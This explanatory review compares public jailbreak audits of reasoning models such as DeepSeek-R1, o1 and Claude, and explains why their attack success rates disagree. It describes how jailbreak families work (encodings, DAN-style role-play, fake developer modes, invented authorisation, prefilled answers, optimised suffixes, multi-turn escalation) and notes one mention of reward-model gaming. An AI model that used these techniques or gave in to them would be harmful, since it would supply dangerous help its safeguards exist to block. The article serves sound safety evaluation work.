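# Which Chat-Era Jailbreak Techniques Still Work on Reasoning Models, and Why Public Audits Disagree

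## Reasoning models, jailbreaks and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. This safety training teaches chat models to decline requests for help with things like fraud, weapons or harassment. Users were sharing ways around these refusals on social media soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave a testable definition of a successful jailbreak. The attacker takes a request P that the model would refuse and sends a modified version P′, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is on topic for P. The attacker uses the ordinary chat interface and cannot see the model's internals.

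A technique family is a group of jailbreaks that work by the same means. Researchers later tried four families from the chat era again on reasoning models:

- Encodings disguise the request in another notation, such as Morse code or Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Wei and colleagues measured several of them in July 2023.
- Role-play gives the model a character to act who ignores the rules. The best-known example, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), spread among ChatGPT users from the winter of 2022–23.
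- Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that a computer search finds and adds to the end of a request. They date from July 2023 and *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).
- Multi-turn escalation starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden one over several exchanges, as Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described in April 2024.

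### What makes a reasoning model different

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer, while a chat model starts answering at once. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better outputs. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning hidden and showed users a summary. Chat models could already write out their reasoning if asked to think step by step. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguish this prompting from reasoning models proper, which write the reasoning unasked. They see no obvious difference in architecture between chat models and most reasoning models, so the difference lies in the training.

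*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model. The researchers began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been trained to predict text but had not yet been through chat training. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 outputs for each. Simple rules scored each output on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the designated tags. Training then reinforced the outputs that scored above their group's average. The rules did not score the content of the reasoning, yet the outputs grew longer, and accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

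The rewards for that experimental model, R1-Zero, had no safety component, but those for the released R1 did. After further rounds of training for readability and general writing, DeepSeek ran a last stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate scoring model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, rated the whole output, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked teaching the model to game the scorer.

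Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as developed from finished chat models and give DeepSeek-V3 as an example, but *DeepSeek-R1* names V3-Base as the starting point. By DeepSeek's account, the chat model V3 and the reasoning model R1 were both trained from that base model. If one resists jailbreaks better than the other, the cause may be the reasoning or the different safety training. Claude allows a cleaner test. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced a single model that could answer almost instantly or reason first. A tester can send it the same prompt with and without extended thinking, the setting that turns the reasoning on.

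The reasoning models that the early audits tested appeared within nine months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give most of the dates below. An asterisk marks a date taken from the model's version name, which can differ from the launch date by days or weeks.

| Date | Model | Availability from its developer, as of 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Shut down 28 July 2025 |
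| 17 December 2024* | o1 (OpenAI) | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Newer models have taken its place |
| 31 January 2025* | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Retired 19 February 2026 |
| 16 April 2025* | o3 (OpenAI) | Shutdown due 11 December 2026 |
| 16 April 2025* | o4-mini (OpenAI) | Shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
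| 14 May 2025* | Claude 4: Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Retired 15 June 2026 |
| 28 May 2025* | DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update of R1 | V3.1 took over in the API on 21 August 2025 |

Newer models have since superseded all of them. OpenAI directs the remaining users of o3 to GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 among its active models. DeepSeek's change log records the switch to V3.1, and DeepSeek (2026) put V4-Pro into general release in August. Retirement also makes old results hard to check, and Anthropic concedes that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. R1 is an exception because both versions came out under an open licence, as VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reported, so anyone with enough hardware can still rerun the tests.

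### Attack success rate

Audits report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), which divides the number of judged successes by a total, but they use different denominators. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) ran each test prompt three times per model and reported the share of runs that ended in a violation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reported the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked. The second practice is common enough that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name "attack success rate" misleading, since such a rate does not give the fraction of attacks that succeed.

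Suppose an audit makes K attempts at each of n requests, and let J be 1 when attempt t at request i counts as a success and 0 when it does not. The two rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{K} J_{it} \qquad\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{requests}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t} J_{it}$$

Counting success by attempt or by request can change which model looks safer. In an invented example, an auditor makes ten attempts at each of ten harmful requests on two models. Model A complies once on each of six requests and otherwise refuses. Model B complies every time on two requests and never on the other eight. Counted by attempt, A has a success rate of 6% (6 of 100) and B has 20% (20 of 100), so A looks safer. Counted by request, A has 60% (6 of 10) and B has 20% (2 of 10), so B looks safer. Both rates are correct, but the first measures how often a single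 attempt works, while the second measures the share of requests on which a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

The two rates are equal when the auditor makes one attempt per request. With more attempts, the rate by requests can only stay the same or rise, so it means little without the attack budget, which is the number of attempts the audit allows for each harmful request. Budgets vary even within one study. Nguyen and colleagues allowed some methods one response per request and another method up to 25.

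Every J in the formulas comes from a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Wei and colleagues labelled outputs by hand, with a separate category for unclear cases, such as answers showing that the model had misread the request. Most later audits automate this step, and the choice of method can affect the result more than any other factor. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three small open models, for a total of 150 cases. They counted 144 successes using a rule that looked only for stock refusal phrases, but only 4 using a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. When they read 50 final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gives no harmful help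 but contains no refusal phrase.

Audit results also depend on what the auditor attacks. Companies often use an external filter, a separate system that screens a model's inputs or outputs; DeepSeek calls its own a risk control system. A test through a company's service may measure the model and filter together, while a test on downloaded weights measures only the model unless the tester adds a filter.

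### Three meanings of "the old technique still works"

Carryover occurs when a family of jailbreak techniques first shown on chat models still works on a reasoning model. Testers have looked for it in three ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The simplest method is to replay an old attack, which means sending the new model a stored prompt, unchanged, that was written against an older model. This is what Chouldechova and colleagues call a transfer attack, one built on one system and aimed at another. Replays take little effort, and anyone can repeat them. A success is bad news for the developer, because the attacker did no new work. A failure is harder to interpret, because the famous prompts are public, developers update their models against them, and a model may have learned to refuse little beyond the exact wording. Wei and colleagues saw something like this in Claude v1.3.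 Every role-play attack on it failed, and it refused even a harmless control request placed inside the same role-play text. Another attack, which combined several other techniques, still succeeded on 84% of their 32 harmful requests.

A tester can instead keep the idea and change the words, for example by writing a new character for a role-play or using a different cipher for an encoding. This comes closer to testing the technique family. Wei and colleagues were referring to technique families when they observed that the same attack principles worked on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, "even if specific prompts require modification". But the success rate then depends partly on how well the tester rewrites the prompts, so a low rate may only mean that the new prompts were poor.

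When a program writes the attack, as with optimised suffixes, the tester can rerun the search on the new model. The program tries variants, scores the results and keeps the best. If the scores come from the new model's answers, the attack is adaptive, meaning that it is revised in response to the model under test. The string it finds may share nothing with the one that worked in 2023, so a suffix from that year can fail when replayed against a model even though a new search on that model succeeds.

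Papers do not always label attacks according to these distinctions. Wei and colleagues report an "adaptive attack" with a 100% success rate on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, counting a request as broken if any of 28 ready-made attacks worked on it. That is closer to a budget of 28 attempts than to an attack that learns from refusals. Krishna and colleagues combined 17 publicly circulated DAN prompts with a probe they describe as an automated jailbreak generator. Their overall figure for each model averages across both, so it cannot show which kind of carryover occurred.

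### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and called the first competing objectives. A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can be written so that refusing would conflict with the first two. To test this, they compared attacks with deliberately weakened versions. With GPT-4, an attack that dictated how the answer should open succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests, but on only 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out the usual language of refusal succeeded on 25%, and the same instructions reversed succeeded on none. These numbers are small (22% is seven requests), but the full attack succeeded more often in both comparisons. The researchers also counted DAN as an example of competing objectives, since it gives the model many instructions about how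 to play the part.

Their second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns its general abilities from a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers, so it can do things it never learned to refuse. Base64 was the main example, and models became vulnerable to it as they became able to read it. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo they succeeded 3% of the time, and 91% of the outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the encoding.

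Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of the commercial models and described their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says the underlying reasons are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from tests in which techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined. This does not rule out the other explanation, because a combined prompt can also exploit the model's training to be helpful more strongly. The strongest attacks in the 2023 tests used both mechanisms.

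It is unclear from these explanations whether reasoning models should be easier or harder to jailbreak. Wei and colleagues argued that a bigger model will not resolve competing objectives, because the conflict is built into what the training rewards. If safety training generalises too narrowly, a more capable model could be more vulnerable, since it can read more ciphers and follow more convoluted instructions. They guessed that a successor to GPT-4 might manage a letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 mostly garbled. OpenAI expected the opposite when it launched o1-preview. It had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them, and said this reasoning would help the model handle situations unlike those in training.

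## What the public audits tested and reported

In the nine months after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, five outside audits reported an overall jailbreak success rate for R1 or its May update: 35%, 45%, 65%, 94% and 100%. The auditors used different requests, attacks and judges, so each rate can be interpreted only alongside the test that produced it.

### The first tests of DeepSeek-R1

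In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested two reasoning models, R1 and o1-preview, along with four chat models. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. They did not name the program or state its attack budget, but described the work as an advance on their earlier Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which generates jailbreaks automatically in several steps. Every model ran at temperature 0, which makes answers as repeatable as possible. Software looked for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

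The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests on R1 and for 13 (26%) on o1-preview. The four chat models fell in between. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* lists 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 96% for Llama 3.1 405B, and a reader's comment under Cisco's post gives 86% for GPT-4o. HackSignal also lists Claude at 26%, which is probably a mistake, since SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives a range for the four chat models that starts at 36%.

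Cisco's comparison gives little support to its suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, may have weakened R1's safeguards. Attacks succeeded on 48 of the 50 requests against Llama 3.1 405B, a chat model, only two fewer than against R1, while the most resistant model, o1-preview, is a reasoning model. The sample is also too small to rank models with similar results. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 16% to 40% for o1-preview and 24% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1's interval is about 93% to 100%, so chance cannot explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview.

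In the same month, the security company Enkrypt AI compared R1 with o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) gives most of the comparisons as multiples. For example, R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and four times as likely to produce insecure code. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* reported that Enkrypt's researchers got harmful content from R1 in 45% of their tests. If the 11-fold difference comes from the same tests, o1's rate was about 4%. Enkrypt also measured things other than jailbreaking, such as bias. It counted 83% of its attempts to draw biased statements from R1 as successes, but found GPT-4o and o1 about equally biased.

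Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) followed on 4 February and tested seven models with one prompt for each of four approaches: a role-play, a request disguised as a programming task, an adversarial prompt that exploits how models represent text, and a mixture. None of the prompts worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four worked on R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi 1.5 and Google's experimental Gemini Flash 2 Thinking, and three worked on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max.

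Four prompts give only a rough picture, since a model that complied with half of all such prompts would still have one chance in sixteen of scoring 0 out of 4. Adversa also paired each approach with a different forbidden question, from making a bomb to hot-wiring a car, so a failure may have as much to do with the question as with the technique. Adversa's text lists two models as vulnerable to the programming prompt and four to the adversarial one, but its table lists four and three. R1's score still looks reliable, because Adversa shows an example of its failure under each approach.

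In *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?*, Sauter scanned R1 with Promptfoo's open-source testing tool and reported failure rates by type of harm, from 78% for disinformation campaigns down to 57% for weapons. For repeating the scan, Sauter recommends combining stored jailbreak templates with adaptive attacks that another model writes. Sauter gave rates only for R1's ten weakest categories, so their 65% average probably overstates the overall failure rate.

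### Comparing reasoning models with each other and with chat models

Protect AI's *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* came out in 2025, soon after Alibaba released Qwen3. Protect AI ran the same library of attack prompts against R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, 65% of the attacks on R1 succeeded, 2.6 times the rate for o4-mini. Protect AI rated R1 high risk, Qwen3 medium risk, and o4-mini and Claude low risk.

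Many attacks still succeeded against models rated low-risk. About 25% worked on o4-mini (65% divided by 2.6), and more than 100 worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly a quarter of the successes on o4-mini involved political opinions, so not all were jailbreaks in the usual sense. Protect AI also repeated a prompt that R1 had refused, and R1 answered it after several attempts.

Neither Protect AI nor the earlier testers matched reasoning models with similar chat models. Krishna and colleagues did so in June 2025, using three pairs of models with downloadable weights:

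- DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3
- QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, both from Alibaba
- NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct

The audit used garak, an open-source security scanner, to run 35 attack tests, called probes, against each model. Garak judged the answers automatically and counted an attack as successful only if the model complied fully. The average attack success rate was 42.51% for the reasoning models and 45.53% for the chat models. Attacks succeeded less often on R1 than on V3 (34.94% against 39.14%) and less often on Nemotron than on Llama (53.50% against 58.64%), while the two Qwen models were almost level (39.08% for QwQ and 38.83% for the chat model).

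The lead of three percentage points depends heavily on the mix of probes. Of the 35 probes, 17 are DAN role-plays, while optimised suffixes and TAP have one probe each. Giving the seven attack categories equal weight reverses the order, with about 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the chat models. Nearly all of the original lead comes from four probes that try to make a model write code for attacking a web page's visitors. The paired models also differ in ways other than reasoning, since the Qwen chat model is a coding specialist and Nemotron is smaller than the Llama model it is paired with. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning makes no large overall difference than that it makes models slightly safer.

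### OpenAI and the US government

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published its results from an exchange in which it and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 alongside its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and its chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The main jailbreak test, StrongREJECT v2, used 60 forbidden questions. OpenAI applied about 20 variations to each question, such as translating it or adding distracting instructions, for a total of roughly 1,200 prompts per model. OpenAI accessed Claude through a public API, and both companies relaxed some of their external filters for the exercise.

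An automatic grader gave each answer a "badness" score. OpenAI reported Goodness@0.1, the average of one minus the badness score over the most harmful tenth of the attempts. This measure is much harsher than an ASR. A model that gives a fully harmful answer to one attempt in ten and refuses the rest has an ASR of 10% by attempts but a Goodness@0.1 of 0.

All four reasoning models resisted most of the attacks, and the two chat models failed noticeably more often. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of that gap. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had steered the user towards something legitimate without openly refusing, and it made this mistake more often on Claude's answers. The questions may also have favoured OpenAI's models, because OpenAI chose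 questions covering areas its own policies prohibit.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the US government's AI tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. NIST described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

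Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI used public jailbreak prompts. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with tasks such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. These ranges probably describe a slightly different measurement from the headline 94%, which is below the DeepSeek range.

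Ticong also reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' services. That is plausible for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, whose weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, so CAISI probably accessed those models through a service. If the developers' filters were active there, they account for part of the gap between 94% and 8%.

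A model can also have a high attack success rate partly because it answers many harmful requests without any attack. HELM, a Stanford test suite, sends the HarmBench requests to models directly, whereas the original benchmark wraps them in 16 attack methods, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HELM's scores from November 2025, in which R1 scored 0.47 out of 1, against 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. HELM uses its own automatic judge, so the score is not exactly a refusal rate, but it suggests that R1 answered around half of the requests with no jailbreak. If so, the attack program in Cisco's test had to overcome refusals on only about half of its 50 requests. However, R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, another of HELM's sets.

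### Newer models in 2026

DeepSeek's later models can refuse direct requests much more reliably and still comply when a jailbreak is added. In *Security Stress Test*, published on 11 May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. They used DeepSeek's official API to send requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but with any of three attacks added, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain.

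One of the three attacks had been shared on social media as a jailbreak for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It uses a fake, unrestricted test mode for developers. The researchers replayed it unmodified, spent about 15 minutes on it and succeeded every time. The other two attacks took 45 and 150 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. One invented a user with special authorisation, and the other supplied the beginning of the model's answer. While jailbroken, V4-Pro kept nearly all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the successes were not limited to vague or useless answers.

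The replay is clear evidence that DeepSeek had not fixed a publicly known weakness before releasing its next model. It is weaker evidence that chat-era techniques still work, because V3.2 is newer than R1 and the prompt was therefore not an old one. However, users were already trying to unlock imaginary developer modes on the early chat models.

Later in May, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, reported Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The testers also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, revising their approach as the conversation went on. The success rates for one model from each of the three largest developers were:

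| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and system prompts of a finished product. Their low single-prompt success rates do not measure how much models have improved since Cisco's test of R1, because Cisco counted success by request, while Conley and Chang counted it by attempt. A successful jailbreak in their test can also be milder than one in FAR.AI's, since profanity was among the content types on which the models failed most often.

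In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and described its method in more detail. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes tests of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For cyber misuse, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. It then reported the results of whichever jailbreak worked best on that model, with other models as judges. In the notation of the earlier ASR formulas, with the index a for the jailbreak, this rate is

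$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best jailbreak}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_{ia}$$

The result is at least the average over all 30 jailbreaks and at most the ASR by requests, which would let the attacker use a different jailbreak for each request. It therefore represents an attacker who finds one good public prompt and uses it for every request.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the cyber requests even with the best jailbreak. That jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models, with and without a jailbreak. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no external filter, and tested the Claude and GPT models through cloud services with the developers' filters on. Both set-ups match what the public can use.

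F5, another security company, regularly updates its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), which in August 2026 gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 97.62 and GPT-5.6 Terra 90.56. These scores are points on F5's own index and do not convert into success rates.

### The audits side by side

A dash in the table marks a detail that the auditor's published summary leaves out.

| Auditor and date | Models | Requests and attack | Judge | Overall result |
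|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, January 2025 | R1, o1-preview and four chat models | 50 HarmBench requests, automated search | Software, checked by people | R1 100%, o1-preview 26% |
| Enkrypt AI, January 2025 | R1, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | — | — | R1 45%, harmful output 11 times as likely as from o1 |
| Adversa AI, February 2025 | R1, o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three others | One prompt for each of four approaches | — | R1 4 of 4; o1, o3-mini and Claude 0 of 4 |
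| Sauter (Promptfoo), undated | R1 | Stored templates and adaptive attacks | — | 57% to 78% in the ten weakest categories |
| Protect AI, 2025 | R1, Qwen3-30B-A3B, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Library of attack prompts | — | R1 65%, o4-mini about 25% |
| Krishna and colleagues, June 2025 | Three pairs of open models | 35 probes, three samples each | Software (garak) | Reasoning 42.51%, chat 45.53% |
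| OpenAI, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 60 questions, about 20 variations each | Automatic grader, with errors reviewed by people | Reasoning models close together, chat models weaker |
| CAISI, in NIST's announcement, September 2025 | Three DeepSeek and four US models | Malicious requests with a common jailbreak | — | R1-0528 94%, US models 8% |
| Struppek and colleagues (FAR.AI), May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Requests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, three attacks | — | 0% for direct requests, 98% to 100% under attack |
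| Conley and Chang (Cisco), May 2026 | 15 closed models | 2,006 single prompts per model, 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all | Pass or fail for each attack | 2.19% to 64.91% single-turn, 7.89% to 88.30% multi-turn |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, other open models, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 30 cyber requests, best of 30 public jailbreaks | Other models | GLM-5.2 refused most requests |

Most of these auditors are independent of the companies whose models they tested, but few have no stake in the results. Cisco, Enkrypt AI, Adversa AI, Promptfoo and Protect AI all sell security testing or protection for AI systems, so alarming results can help their business. CAISI sells no product, but the Commerce Secretary presented its 2025 evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. Krishna's co-author Erick Galinkin works at NVIDIA, which made one of the six models in their study.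 OpenAI tested its own o3 and o4-mini as well as Anthropic's Claude. FAR.AI made none of the models it tested.

The audits contain little evidence about Claude as a reasoning model. Cisco and Adversa AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Enkrypt AI used Claude 3 Opus, neither of which has extended thinking. Protect AI did not state its extended thinking setting for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and NIST's announcement does not state the setting for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI turned reasoning on by default for both Claude 4 models and labelled the extra runs in which it turned reasoning off.

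## How reasoning changes a model's response to a jailbreak

In Cisco's test, o1-preview was the most resistant model and R1 the least, though both are reasoning models. Writing out reasoning before an answer is therefore not enough to protect a model. The gap could come from their safety training, how they use the reasoning, or an external filter around o1-preview.

### From prompt to answer

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example of the process working as intended. A user asked o1 for payment advice that would help them avoid the police, writing the request in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The prompt told o1 to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified it as a request for help evading the law, checked it against OpenAI's policy, and noted that the user was trying to trick it.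 It then refused.

Each of these steps can help or hinder the attacker. When a model decodes or restates a request, it puts the harmful content into plain words, which safety training is more likely to have covered. But better decoding also makes some attacks possible for the first time, as happened with Base64 on the early chat models.

The model then has to recognise the harmful intent, and reasoning doesn't always help. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared Gemini, Claude and GPT models as detectors of attack prompts, with and without reasoning. Every model scored higher without reasoning on F1, a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The test allowed only a little reasoning, with a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini and Claude and the low setting for GPT. The models were also explicitly told to classify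 the prompts, which is easier than spotting an attack while trying to answer it.

A model that recognises the intent behind a request can check it against a policy, if its training included one. This check helps little when the attacker has reworded the request so that no rule clearly forbids it.

A model's reasoning may contain harmful material even if its answer doesn't. *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1 a safety score of 35% on HarmBench without the risk control system, but 58% with the reasoning hidden. The chat model V3 scored 67%. DeepSeek attributes R1's weak results on this benchmark to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, so the scores are weaker evidence about dangerous help than they seem.

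### Two approaches to safety training

OpenAI trained o1 to check its policy by a method it calls deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. For each of a set of safety-related prompts, it adds the relevant written rules to the model's instructions and collects the reasoning and answers that the model produces. A scoring model that has access to the rules filters out poor examples.
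3. It removes the rules from the instructions and trains the model to imitate the remaining examples. The model learns to recall the rules and reason about them when the prompt doesn't contain them.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that the scoring model rates highly.

OpenAI contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge outputs against written principles. OpenAI says those methods use the rules only to label examples, so the trained model has to infer the rules from the labels.

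DeepSeek's safety training for R1 is closer to the older methods. The company used its guidelines only to label the scoring model's training data, so R1 could earn a high score without mentioning a rule.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in much more than its safety method, deliberative alignment, so the comparison can't show how much that method contributed.

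Attempts to copy the method suggest that it leaves some of a model's earlier behaviour in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used larger reasoning models to write policy-based reasoning and trained six small chat models to imitate it. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. Many of these failures were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to the same request, often more than half were safe.

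The unsafe answers also stayed closer to what the original chat model would have produced, judging by the models' internal representations. Choosing the answer least similar to the chat model's out of eight cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and this still worked after reinforcement learning. This suggests that the old behaviour survived the new training, although similarity alone doesn't prove where an unsafe answer came from. The small models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to o1.

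### More reasoning on o1

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. The researchers ran o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, without training them against the attacks. Each model stayed the same at every level, so the design isolates the effect of longer reasoning, but it doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

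The clearest gains came from artificial tasks with an unambiguous right answer. In one set, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. Adding more examples of the wrong behaviour to the block made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning.

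Attack success did not always fall steadily as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, the model couldn't follow the instruction to multiply by seven, so a little more at first helped the attacker. Reasoning also reduced the success of instructions planted in web pages, to zero in most settings. It helped protect the model in nearly all tasks even against attackers who could directly optimise its internal representation of the input, though a strong enough version of this attack still worked.

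Results on harmful requests were mixed. The researchers combined 60 forbidden questions with 35 jailbreaks from social media and research papers, and measured Goodness@0.1, a score based on the most harmful tenth of the answers. The score rose almost continuously as the model reasoned more. This result bears most directly on whether chat-era jailbreaks still work on reasoning models, because the researchers used existing jailbreaks without adapting them to o1.

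More reasoning gave little protection against an adaptive attack in which another reasoning model rewrote each request up to 25 times, using feedback from its failures. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grader than to the model under attack. The rewritten requests often dropped the harmful purpose, and the grader counted general information as a successful attack even when OpenAI's policy allowed it.

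The researchers give the same explanation for requests reworded in the past tense. Prompts packed with examples of compliance succeeded up to 25% of the time with the reworded requests, compared with less than 5% with the original wording, and extra reasoning didn't clearly lower the success rate. In one case, the grader marked an answer about how people had plagiarised academic work as a failure, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it. The explanation is plausible, but it is the developer's own reading of its model's failures, and some of the reworded requests may have drawn out detail that would help someone cause harm.

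Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
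| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

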